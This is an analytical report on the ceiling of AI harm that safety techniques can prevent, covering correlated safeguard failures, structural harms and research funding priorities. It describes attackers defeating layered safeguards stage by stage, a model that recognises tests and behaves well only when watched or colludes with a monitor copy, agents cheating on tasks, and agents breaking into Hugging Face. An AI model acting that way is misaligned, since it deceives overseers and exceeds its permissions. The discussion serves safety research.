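Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that reliability models for redundant components assume a fixed pattern of demands on the system, but an attacker can choose inputs that exploit weaknesses the safeguards share.

Attackers can also learn from each failure. Suppose three independent safeguards each let through one attempt in ten. Someone guessing at random would need about 1,000 attempts to get past all three. An attacker who can tell which safeguard blocked an attempt, and can reuse the tricks that beat the earlier ones, would need only about 30. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a series of safeguards one stage at a time.

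Alotaibi and Ahmed's own experiment shows how much the choice of calculation matters. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, weakly protected older model, and tested them with an automated attacker that had information about them. One safeguard, a separate AI model that classifies requests and answers, did nearly all the blocking, so they also tested the other six without it.

When the researchers attacked those six safeguards one at a time, between 65% and 75% of attacks succeeded, compared with 74% when there were no safeguards. When they attacked all six together, 57% succeeded, so the combination was only slightly better than the best single safeguard, which let through 65%. If the safeguards had failed independently, 14% of attacks would have got past all six. A better prediction is 47%, the share of harmful requests that had succeeded against every one of the safeguards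 when attacked separately.

The classifier alone let through 3% of attacks, and all seven safeguards together let through 2%, a difference too small to be meaningful. A different attack, in which a language model rewrote the harmful requests, succeeded 19% of the time against the classifier, close to its 22% success rate without safeguards. Today's strongest safeguards may well hold up better, but the experiment shows that combining scores from different attacks can be misleading.

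It also illustrates a drawback of adding layers, since the seven safeguards together refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, while the unprotected model refused 8%. An estimate of the maximum harm that safeguards could prevent while AI systems remain useful could not include this combination, however many attacks it stopped.

Safeguards with different weaknesses can still fail if an attacker combines methods. *Deep Ignorance* tested training-data filtering alongside circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of dangerous subjects. Circuit breaking helps when a user pastes the missing information into the prompt, which filtering can't protect against. Filtering holds up much longer under further training, which quickly undoes circuit breaking. Together, the two techniques protected against many single attacks, but no model withstood an attacker who both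 retrained it and supplied the missing text.

The adversary could also be the AI system itself. A model that can recognise tests might behave well during safety training, in red-team exercises and whenever it expects a monitor to read its reasoning. Its developer would then see three reassuring results that all depended on the same ability. If the monitor is a copy of the model, the two may also share blind spots or collude.

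Layers are still useful despite these problems. Developers can combine safeguards that work in different ways, such as fixed rules and an AI judge. Limits on what an agent can access may hold even if its training has failed. An adversary also may not know about every safeguard. A company can give the same refusal no matter which safeguard blocked a request, so that the attacker in the earlier example can't easily solve the three problems separately. A misaligned model may be unable to probe a hidden monitoring system without setting off an alarm.

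Secrecy protects less when attackers share what they learn or an employee leaks the details. It can also have unexpected effects. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly because they didn't know how they would be scored.

It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that accidental failures of very different safeguards are independent, provided someone tests this, but this is a poor assumption when a determined attacker is trying to defeat them.

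### How correlation changes the ceiling

In the invented example where current techniques could prevent 38% of AI harm, misuse accounted for 40 units of projected harm, of which 28 were within reach. Suppose three safeguards protect against those 28 units and each would miss 40% of the harm on its own. The table shows how the ceiling depends on β if the rest of the example stays the same.

| Share of each safeguard's misses with a common cause (β) | Harm within reach that gets past all three | Ceiling for all AI harm |
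|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.4% | 42% |
| 50% | 20.8% | 38% |
| 100% | 40% | 33% |

An analyst who wrongly assumed independence when β was 50% would overestimate the ceiling by about four percentage points. The error is fairly small because the safeguards can't reach most of the remaining harm in this example. But the amount of misuse that gets past them would be more than three times what the analyst expected.

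Stronger safeguards can make the ceiling even less sensitive to correlation. If each one misses only 10%, raising β from zero to 10% lowers the ceiling by about 0.3 points, but lets through more than ten times as much of the harm within reach. That increase may be tolerable for small frauds. For an epidemic, a tenfold error in the chance that every safeguard fails could change the decision to release a model.

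An analyst also has to avoid counting a common cause twice. If the estimate of reach already excludes criminals who use unprotected open-weight models, the analyst should not also raise β to account for them.

Testing all the safeguards together avoids the need to estimate β. Anthropic's bounty programmes did this for its classifiers, so their results already include any overlap between the components. Nobody outside the companies can test account monitoring this way. Multiplying a red-team result by a guess about monitoring still assumes that the tested safeguards and the monitoring fail independently.

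## Which harms remain when AI systems behave as intended?

If every AI model did exactly what its developer intended and refused every request its developer had prohibited, nobody could jailbreak a chatbot or strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and no agent would cheat on its tasks. Current techniques fall far short of this. Improving them couldn't prevent the harms that would still occur in this scenario, at least while developers kept the same rules.

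The obvious sources of this harm are companies that intend it, such as one that builds an app for making fake nudes, and mistakes by systems built with good intentions. The rest comes from people, companies and governments using AI systems that work as advertised.

### Harmful projects made from harmless requests

An attacker might use a model to write a phishing email that tells an employee a project deadline is close and asks her to open a link. Only the page behind the link is malicious, and the model has no access to it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

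A propagandist could use a model to spread disinformation even if it refused to write anything false, by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

Stronger defences against jailbreaks don't prevent people from misusing outputs the model is meant to provide, because they don't need a jailbreak to get them. Some outputs, however, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse to produce them without knowing anything about the user.

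Developers can still prevent some of the remaining misuse. A developer can tell little from a request for one email, but much more when an account asks for 5,000 emails to the staff of one bank and then for a copy of the bank's login page. Narayanan and Kapoor think investigators can recognise misuse afterwards more easily than a model can while it is answering, because investigators see the account's whole history and sometimes the attack itself. They class this monitoring as a defence outside the model, but it still counts as a model-level technique because the developer runs it. Some of the disagreement about what developers can do is therefore about which defences count as part of the model.

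### Obedient systems and seizures of power

A coup needs people willing to carry it out. The August 1991 coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. AI systems that ran surveillance, drones and government offices exactly as instructed would remove this check.

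*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that person. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the armed forces later use. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI capabilities in hacking, strategy and weapons design for themselves. Perfect obedience to the developer would not prevent the second, because the developer intended the secret loyalty.

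A government could also gain this kind of power lawfully, by automating its tax office, police and courts one contract at a time. Kulveit and colleagues think the result might look good, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. But a state that could predict and stop every protest would have little reason to listen to protesters.

Nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, so the evidence comes from history and from reasoning about what AI could replace. The argument seems strong for armed forces, where the need for human cooperation has often limited what leaders could do. It is less useful for predicting when a coup could happen, since that would require AI systems that can do most of the work of an army or a ministry.

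The best argument for model-level techniques is that developers could train models to refuse, as the Soviet troops did. A rule against helping anyone, including the developer's own chief executive, seize power illegitimately would extend refusal training to a new subject. Davidson and colleagues also recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems.

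A blatant request for help seizing power would be easy to recognise, but other requests are ambiguous. Ranking officials by loyalty might be part of a purge or a routine security review, and a model asked to plan policing for a postponed election may be unable to determine whether the postponement is legal. Governments can also put pressure on developers or train their own models. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, cites the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a worrying example of state control over AI companies. Refusals might therefore stop some sudden seizures of power but do little to prevent governments from accumulating power legally.

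### Job loss and the labour share

People can lose their jobs to AI systems that do the work well, without a fault in any system. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American GDP stayed at around 60% for over a century. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and most people's spending depends mainly on what they earn. If companies paid for AI instead of workers, much of the income that workers now earn would go to the AI's owners.

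Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60, and AI doubles output to 200. If workers' share falls to 40%, they receive 80 units and are better off, although they have less influence over what the economy produces. If their share falls to 20%, they receive 40 units and are a third poorer. Kulveit and colleagues call the first kind of outcome relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

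*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the same chain of events, from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who can't afford to live. It places much of the risk management later in that chain, in how society integrates AI and provides for people's needs.

American job figures showed little sign of AI displacing workers when Kapoor and Narayanan discussed them in May 2026. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who had pointed out that unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the effects on jobs to be slow because companies first have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation.

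Those figures are good evidence against sudden mass unemployment up to that point, but much weaker evidence about what happens next. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI steadily takes over every task, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. Both sides would therefore expect wages to rise at an early stage. Unemployment can also stay low while the labour share falls, if people keep their jobs but profits grow faster than pay.

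Model-level techniques can do little to prevent job losses. A model that refused paid work would prevent them, but it would be much less useful. Developers could try to build tools that assist workers instead of replacing them, but the same tool can do either. An assistant that doubles every programmer's output might lead one company to start more projects and another to dismiss half its programmers. Kulveit and colleagues list what distinguishes helpful assistance from harmful displacement as an open research question.

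The more direct remedies are taxes and redistribution. Wider ownership of shares in AI companies might also help, though Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that owning capital doesn't secure power during rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy held a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

### Competition that rewards haste

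Competition could lead people to gradually stop supervising AI systems, even if the systems never disobey anyone. For example, two banks might use the same model to assess loans. One has an employee check every decision, which takes a day, and the other approves loans in a minute. If customers prefer the faster bank, the careful one has to drop its checks or lose business. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure across the economy, and between states that fear falling behind their rivals in defence or administration.

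Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares cars and social media to show that competition has mixed effects on safety. When a car fails, people can usually tell, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers. The harms of social media are much harder to trace to one product, and TikTok's success pressured its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Even with cars, decades passed before people expected manufacturers to be responsible for safety.

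Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason to expect countries to race each other into reckless use of AI, because accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no comparable race to build nuclear power stations. The argument is reasonable for loan decisions and hospital software, but they leave out military AI, where the pressure to remove human checks may be greatest.

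Safety techniques can reduce this pressure by making safeguards less expensive to run. Anthropic's newest classifier design needs about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that ran a full classifier on every exchange, so a competitor has less to gain by omitting such safeguards. Jackson (2026) makes a related argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, that governments should make resilience and risk management core parts of a competitive national strategy.

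AI could also help rivals keep agreements. Two companies might both be willing to test their models for an extra month but suspect each other of cheating. An AI inspector could read each company's records and report only whether the company had kept its promise, without revealing trade secrets. Kulveit and colleagues also want more investment in tools for cooperation and bargaining. An inspector would make agreements easier to check, but both companies would have to trust it, and it wouldn't help if either would rather get ahead than agree to a delay.

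### How could people lose influence gradually?

Kulveit and colleagues combine job loss, competition and state power in a single argument. It requires no sudden jump in AI capabilities and no system that plots against people. It has six premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on their side through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and also because the systems need human work and thought.
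3. If AI does the work and thinking instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some harmful outcomes, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can spread to the rest.
6. If people lose enough influence over all of them, they can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

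Most of the argument depends on the second premise, which Kulveit and colleagues support with history. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to provide schools and extend political rights, while governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Norway, however, has large oil revenues and has remained a democracy, so strong institutions can apparently survive when a government needs its taxpayers less. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its offices and serve in its army, and advanced AI might remove those needs as well.

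The third premise requires AI to replace people in most important roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, questions their shared assumption that AI progress will continue without interruption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of important decisions, because organisations normally want a system to succeed at less important work first. That would slow this replacement but might not stop it, since a system that keeps succeeding will keep getting more authority.

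A natural objection to the fifth premise is that governments can regulate companies and voters can replace governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such influence can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it no longer depends on citizens for money but they depend on it, which gives it new power over them.

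The last premise is the hardest to accept, because people could lose a great deal of influence and still live well. Kulveit and colleagues write that modern tools have helped Indigenous artists in North America make and share more work than before, while their cultures remain marginal in the surrounding countries. Narayanan and Kapoor regard inequality, concentrated power and democratic decline as extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. The argument for a large loss of influence is considerably stronger than the argument for extinction.

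Nobody has good measurements of how far the process has gone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. Without such data, an analyst can't reliably estimate this pathway's share of baseline harm.

Developers could provide some of the remedies. Kulveit and colleagues want them to test how well models can influence people's emotions or create new ideologies, and to monitor the effects on users after release. They also suggest AI delegates, which would represent people's interests in dealings too fast or complicated for them to follow.

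An AI delegate can present someone's case well but can't give that person bargaining power. For example, a union with a skilled AI delegate still has little leverage if the employer can replace strikers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They expect rules that limit AI's role to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that give up AI's economic benefits could be outcompeted by countries that don't.

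### Should defences depend on developers?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. When computer worms began spreading across the internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws and released fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. These defences worked regardless of who the attacker was. Similarly, screening orders for synthetic DNA would hinder even someone who learned how to make a pathogen from a textbook.

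They group their proposals into four kinds:

- *General social strength*, such as protecting the free press and fair labour markets.
- *Capacity to respond*, such as technical expertise in government and transparency from developers.
- *Defences useful in any future*, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.
- *Wider access and competition*, including open models, which would help if AI remains an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

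Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people who disagree about AI risk can agree on the first three. The first is the most relevant to job loss and concentrated power, but also the least specific. An analyst would need a policy for achieving a goal like "protect the free press" to estimate how much harm it could prevent.

They object to relying on developers mainly because this defence can fail all at once. If governments count on a few companies to keep a dangerous ability to themselves, one leaked model or one cheaper training method could defeat the whole policy. Limiting advanced AI to a few companies also gives those companies more power.

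Others think the best place to intervene is at the developer. A developer can change a model for every customer on the same day, whereas thousands of hospitals and schools have to install each software fix themselves. Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its makers, and that this justifies restricting what companies may release. Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

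Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can adopt AI faster than large organisations can, that restricting access may help in the short run, and that governments have invested too little in resilience. In their 2024 essay, they also admit that downstream defences place a heavy burden on everyone else.

Some of the harm caused by defences became visible in November 2026. Linford (2026), in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck*, reports that bank executives and the US National Security Agency told Congress that rushed repairs for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, describe the first true wave of unintended consequences from increasingly powerful AI. The repairs may still have been worthwhile, since attackers might have done more damage through the unrepaired flaws. But an estimate of the harm that resilience prevents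 should subtract the harm that the defences cause.

Developers can delay hacking and biological weapons attacks while others prepare, so the two approaches work well together against these harms. The case for relying on developers is much weaker for concentrated power or a race between companies, because a developer can't be a neutral check on its own influence and may lose customers if it slows down alone.

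### How much depends on the definition of a safety technique?

In the invented example where techniques prevented 38% of all harm, structural harm had a reach of only 0.1. A broader set of techniques could include refusing to help with illegitimate seizures of power, checking agreements between rivals and representing people through AI delegates. The table divides the 25 units of structural harm among four sources, again using invented numbers, and keeps efficacy at 0.5.

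| Source of harm | Units of harm | Reach, current rules | Reach, broader techniques | Extra units prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | 8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Job loss | 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Competition | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Other loss of influence | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Total | 25 | | | 2.6 |

The ceiling would rise from about 38% to 41%, but only part of that increase would come from existing techniques. Developers could already train models to refuse help with a coup, using the same methods they use for weapons requests. Trusted AI inspectors and reliable delegates still need research. Adding only the refusals gives a ceiling of about 40%.

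AI advisers are harder to classify because they could add to the harm they are supposed to prevent. A parliament could already use a model to check whether a bill would give one minister control of the courts, and a small regulator could use one to help read thousands of company filings. This might prevent serious harm if the institutions acted on the advice. However, Kulveit and colleagues list politicians' growing reliance on AI for advice and legislation among the ways people could lose influence.

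Current safety techniques appear to prevent little of the harm from concentrated power partly because they are defined narrowly. Developers have mostly designed refusals to stop customers from misusing AI, but they could extend these refusals to governments and their own executives. Job loss is different because an employer who replaces a worker with AI is using the system as intended, and no safeguard can prevent that without making the system less useful to the employer.

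## How should a ceiling estimate guide research spending?

A funder who wants to reduce harm from AI can pay for research on new safety techniques or for wider use of existing ones. A high ceiling favours wider use, because existing techniques could still prevent a lot of harm, while a low ceiling favours research on new ones. Health funders have long faced this choice, and in 1996 a committee set up by the World Health Organization proposed a way to make it.

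### Four parts of a disease burden

The committee drew a disease's burden as a rectangle with four parts, which Fraser (2000) describes in *Overlooked opportunities for investing in health research and development*:

- harm that existing methods already avert
- harm that better use of existing methods would avert at a reasonable cost
- harm that existing methods could avert only at too high a cost
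- harm that no existing method can avert

When a good method wasn't reaching people, the committee recommended research on health systems and policy, such as why clinics didn't offer it. When a method cost too much, it recommended that biomedical researchers look for a cheaper one, and when no method existed, that they try to develop one. The size of each part roughly indicated how much priority that kind of research deserved. The committee then considered how likely the research was to succeed and whether enough was already under way.

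Research can also move harm from one part to another. When Fraser wrote, a vaccine against a common cause of pneumonia existed but few people received it, so research on delivery could avert more cases. A newer vaccine might protect very young children, but it would probably be too expensive for many places. If it worked, those cases would move from the part that no method can avert to the part that is too expensive to avert, and researchers would then have to lower the vaccine's cost.

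The cost of an AI safeguard includes lost usefulness as well as money. A classifier that blocks nearly all biology questions may prevent some harm, but it belongs in the part that is too costly. The table applies the scheme to fake sexual images of real people.

| Part of the harm | Example | Research needed |
|---|---|---|
| Averted now | A mainstream image generator refuses to undress someone in a photograph | None in the committee's scheme |
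| Avertable with better use of existing methods | A smaller service has no such filter | How to get companies to adopt filters and common standards |
| Avertable only at too high a cost | A generator could stop more abuse by refusing to edit any photograph of a person | More precise filters, or cheap ways to check consent |
| Not yet avertable | Someone strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and uses it privately | Safeguards that survive modification |

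*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the science of preventing this kind of abuse as comparatively mature. It identifies the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, low adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove. If that is right, most of the remaining harm would fall in the second and fourth rows of the table, though nobody has measured how much falls in each.

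Some harms are hard to classify. The company behind the nude-image app used in Almendralejo would not have added a filter voluntarily, so better use of existing methods could avert that harm only if the estimate counts measures that a law could force the company to take.

### Did health funders neglect delivery?

Leroy, Habicht and colleagues (2007), in *Current priorities in health research funding and lack of impact*, found that 97% of child health research grants were for developing new technology. The grants came from the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation, according to *Setting Priorities in Child Health Research Investments for South Africa*. Leroy and colleagues estimated that the new technology could reduce child deaths by 22%, a third of what full use of existing technology could achieve. Full use would therefore cut deaths by about 66%, close to the 63% that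 Jones and colleagues had estimated in 2003.

Leroy and colleagues concluded that delivery and use needed much more research, which seems right, but their two percentages don't prove it. The 66% applies only if every child receives existing treatments, which research can't guarantee. A study might find that families avoid a clinic because they can't afford the fees, but the fees might not change. To match the 22% from new technology, delivery research would have to close a third of the gap between current and full use. Still, only 3% of grants went to anything other than new technology, so researchers had probably left unanswered many questions about delivery that would have been inexpensive to study.

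The deadline also affects which research looks best. Fontaine, Kosek and colleagues (2009), in *Setting Research Priorities To Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Diarrhoea by 2015*, had experts score 154 research questions on five criteria, such as whether researchers could answer the question and how much disease the answer might prevent. Of the 31 highest-scoring questions, 13 were about health systems and policy, and 11 were about the disease's causes and spread or the value of existing treatments in different settings. Only four were about new treatments, compared with 18 of the 31 lowest-scoring questions.

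Fontaine and colleagues say this is unsurprising, because a new vaccine would have had only six years to reduce deaths. The experts also worried that new treatments would at first reach only people who could pay. Research on health policy and systems did well in all five of the WHO's priority exercises on child deaths, and *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* likewise attributes this to the urgency of the problem. With a deadline of 2040, the experts might have ranked new vaccines much higher.

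### An invented spending decision

Suppose projected AI harm is 100 units and existing techniques could avert 50 of them at full adoption. Adoption is now 40%, so they avert 20. A funder can afford one of two projects. A campaign would raise adoption to 60% and avert 10 more units. A research programme might produce a new technique that averts 30 units, but it has a 20% chance of success, so it would avert 6 units on average, which makes the campaign the better choice.

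Changing one assumption at a time shows how secure that ranking is.

| Assumption | Units averted by the campaign | Average units averted by the new technique |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 6 |
| Existing techniques could avert only 25 units | 5 | 6 |
| The campaign has a 50% chance of success | 5 | 6 |
| The new technique has a 40% chance of success | 10 | 12 |
| Only 60% of systems adopt the new technique | 10 | 3.6 |

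The campaign is the better choice if existing techniques could avert more than 30 units. A ceiling estimate can therefore be useful even if it is imprecise. If the analyst is confident that the ceiling is between 40% and 60%, the funder should choose the campaign. If the range is 20% to 50%, the estimate doesn't show which option is better.

The example also assumes that benefits are proportional to adoption. For misuse, the campaign might avert far fewer than 10 units, because criminals could move to the 40% of systems without safeguards. Spending on adoption probably reduces harm from errors more than harm from misuse, since users don't seek out error-prone systems.

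The two projects can also help each other. At 40% adoption, a successful new technique would avert only 12 units rather than 30. If the campaign had already taught companies to install safeguards promptly, and 60% adopted the technique, it would avert 18.

### Where the committee's scheme fails

Fraser thought the scheme worked for a disease like pneumonia but would lead funders to overlook other important research.

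Sometimes nobody knows the size of the burden. Fraser's examples include family violence and infections caught in hospital, which researchers had studied in few countries. This uncertainty is probably the most serious problem in the case of AI. Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic ranged from 0.15% to 13%, and researchers have no good measure of how much influence people are losing to AI systems.

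A funder in this position may do best to pay for measurement first. Suppose the funder in the example thinks existing techniques could avert either 50 units or 10, with equal probability. The campaign would then avert either 10 units or 2, an average of 6, the same as the new technique. If a study revealed the true figure in advance, the funder could choose the campaign if the figure was 50 and the new technique if it was 10. That would avert either 10 units or 6, an average of 8, so the study would be worth 2 units.

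The committee's scheme directs money towards harm that nobody yet averts, which makes sense only if current protection lasts. Fraser points to the former Soviet Union, where events after the collapse suggested that losing a political system can greatly damage health. AI safeguards can also weaken, for example when someone publishes a new jailbreak or an open-weight model catches up with a closed one. In the spending example, existing techniques avert 20 units of harm. If attackers would otherwise halve that, research that keeps the safeguards working prevents 10 units of harm, as much as the adoption campaign, yet the scheme would give this research no priority.

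Some causes contribute to many harms. By one estimate that Fraser cites, ten risk factors, including tobacco, accounted for 38% of the world's disease burden, and that list left out social factors such as the status of women. Competition between AI companies is similar, because a company in a hurry may neglect both its defences against misuse and its tests for misalignment. Suppose outside audits would avert 3 units of each of four harms, while the best specialised project for each harm would avert 5 units of that harm alone. Audits would avert less of each harm than the specialised project for it, but they would avert 12 units in total, more than any other single project.

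Finally, a worldwide total can hide local differences. Before a good vaccine existed, a bacterium called Hib caused meningitis in 0.2% of young children in most of the United States, but in ten times that share of Alaska's indigenous children. Differences between countries may matter less for AI, since people in many countries use the same few models, but differences between companies are large. In Gray Swan's tests, the rate of cheating ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% across models. The developer of the worst model could achieve a lot by copying its rivals, but improving the best model much further requires new research.

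Fraser instead proposes scoring projects openly on a wider set of criteria. At a workshop in Nairobi in 1999, malaria researchers scored 25 possible activities from 1 to 5 on each of eight criteria and added up the scores. When they disagreed, they recorded the range of scores and used the midpoint. An outsider can check how the ranking would change with different criteria. But a project that scored 5 on seven criteria and 1 on feasibility would get 36 out of 40, even if it were almost certain to fail. Multiplying the harm averted by the chance of success, as in the spending example, avoids this problem.

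### Where does AI safety money go?

Philanthropists spend about $1 on AI safety and security research for every $400 that companies and others invest in advancing AI capabilities, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026). The ratio leaves out safety research funded by companies and governments, so the full imbalance is smaller.

Philanthropic funding is also concentrated in a few organisations. A fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months, and its grantees suddenly lost their support when FTX collapsed in 2022. Independent research on AI-assisted hacking has received almost no philanthropic funding, partly because it falls between AI safety and ordinary cybersecurity. That may be changing, since the Hewlett Foundation announced a $100 million programme in July 2026 that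 includes protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats.

Neglect is a good reason to fund a subject if its best projects lack money, but a weaker one if it lacks people who can do the work. The Paris Peace Forum's white paper reports that research on AI and hacking needs a rare combination of machine-learning and security skills, and that large AI companies attract many of the people who have both by offering better pay and computing power. A funder might therefore have to pay for training and salaries before new projects can start.

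There is less information on how AI safety researchers divide their effort between developing new techniques and getting existing ones used. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 AI safety papers published up to November 2023, about two thirds of which proposed or tested ways to reduce harm. This share isn't comparable to the 97% in child health, because it counts papers instead of grants and because testing an existing technique can help companies decide whether to adopt it. Kasirzadeh's figures don't show how many of the papers studied why companies fail to use techniques that work.

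### What would experts fund?

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical research on a scale from 1 to 5. Each specialist rated only areas they knew. Importance meant how much solving an area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would reduce the risk of severe harm. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress. The table gives average ratings for some of the areas.

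| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge in larger models | 5.00 | 4.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 |
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain for AI systems | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 |

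O'Brien and colleagues ranked research areas by multiplying the two ratings, and six of the top ten were about improving tests for dangerous abilities. Tests don't prevent harm by themselves, so these areas would have no obvious place in the 1996 scheme. They make more sense as a response to the unknown burden.

A low tractability rating means only that $10 million isn't enough. Access control may need a programme costing several times as much, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger and longer projects for this kind of security work. A government could reasonably fund such a programme even if a small foundation should not.

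The exact order of the ranking means little, because only three people rated the importance of the top area and about nine in ten invitees did not take part in the survey. The survey also left out policy and governance, so it can't show whether the experts would have preferred to spend the money on adoption.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, did include policy. They consulted more than 20 experts and produced two lists of ten priorities. One ranks priorities by importance, and the other by cost-effectiveness, taking difficulty and existing work into account. Only two priorities appear on both lists: sharing information about threats and incidents, and managing the risks of AI agents. The top priority for importance was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, while the top priority for cost-effectiveness was a public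 library of security tools and guidance.

The difference matters because the right list depends on the size of the budget. A public library is cheap to build but probably wouldn't prevent much harm by itself. Once a government has paid for the cheap projects, it will have to take on difficult ones to achieve more. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

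Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies. Standards for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The experts' scores determined the ranking and RAND arranged an independent review, but Irregular's staff helped design the process.

Both recent agendas treat adoption as a serious problem. Gekker and colleagues note that cost and a lack of organisational capacity can delay fixes that already exist. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. They also call for new research on open-weight models and on tests that models can't recognise, two areas where existing methods are weak.

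### Timing and faster AI progress

New techniques lose value if they arrive late. In the spending example, if the harm would occur evenly over ten years and the new technique takes five years to develop, the technique averts only 3 units on average instead of 6. The campaign also loses value if companies take years to respond, but they can start with techniques that already exist.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the timing of safety research at a single AI company over 18 months, during which its systems go from automating programming to outperforming top experts. The company starts by using 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Gan finds that extra safety research should generally come early, because what researchers learn early reduces the danger for the rest of the period.

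Computing power for safety research can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it also delays better products and prolongs exposure to existing systems. In Gan's main scenario, taking it from customers is better if their share of the company's computing power would rise from 45% to more than 63.5% once capability research ends. Below that threshold, slowing capability research is better. The risk figures are assumptions, so the model is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for setting a budget.

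Safety research can also speed up AI progress. One of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents worried that their top-ranked area would do this, because a developer who can forecast which abilities will emerge may also learn how to produce them sooner. If the research programme in the spending example averted 6 units of harm on average but added 4 by speeding up progress, its net benefit would be only 2. Gan finds that such side effects also make it much more important to learn how safety research works before committing to a fixed share of computing power. Adoption work probably carries less of this risk, since it mostly spreads techniques that developers already know.

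### What if alignment is easy, or hard?

Researchers disagree about whether today's alignment techniques will work on much more capable systems, and the answer could reverse the ranking of projects. Suppose misalignment accounts for 40 units of projected harm. At full adoption, existing techniques could avert 36 of them if alignment is easy, but only 4 if it is hard. A new technique, if it succeeded, would avert half of the harm that existing ones can't. Its chance of success is 20% if alignment is easy and 10% if it is hard. The table shows the average number of units each project would avert.

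| Project | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Raising adoption from 40% to 60% | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Developing a new technique | 0.4 | 1.8 |

A funder who thought the two cases equally likely would choose adoption, which averts 4 units of harm on average, compared with 1.1 for the new technique. But misalignment would probably do more harm if alignment is hard than if it is easy. If it would do more than about seven times as much, the new technique is the better choice, despite its 90% chance of failure.

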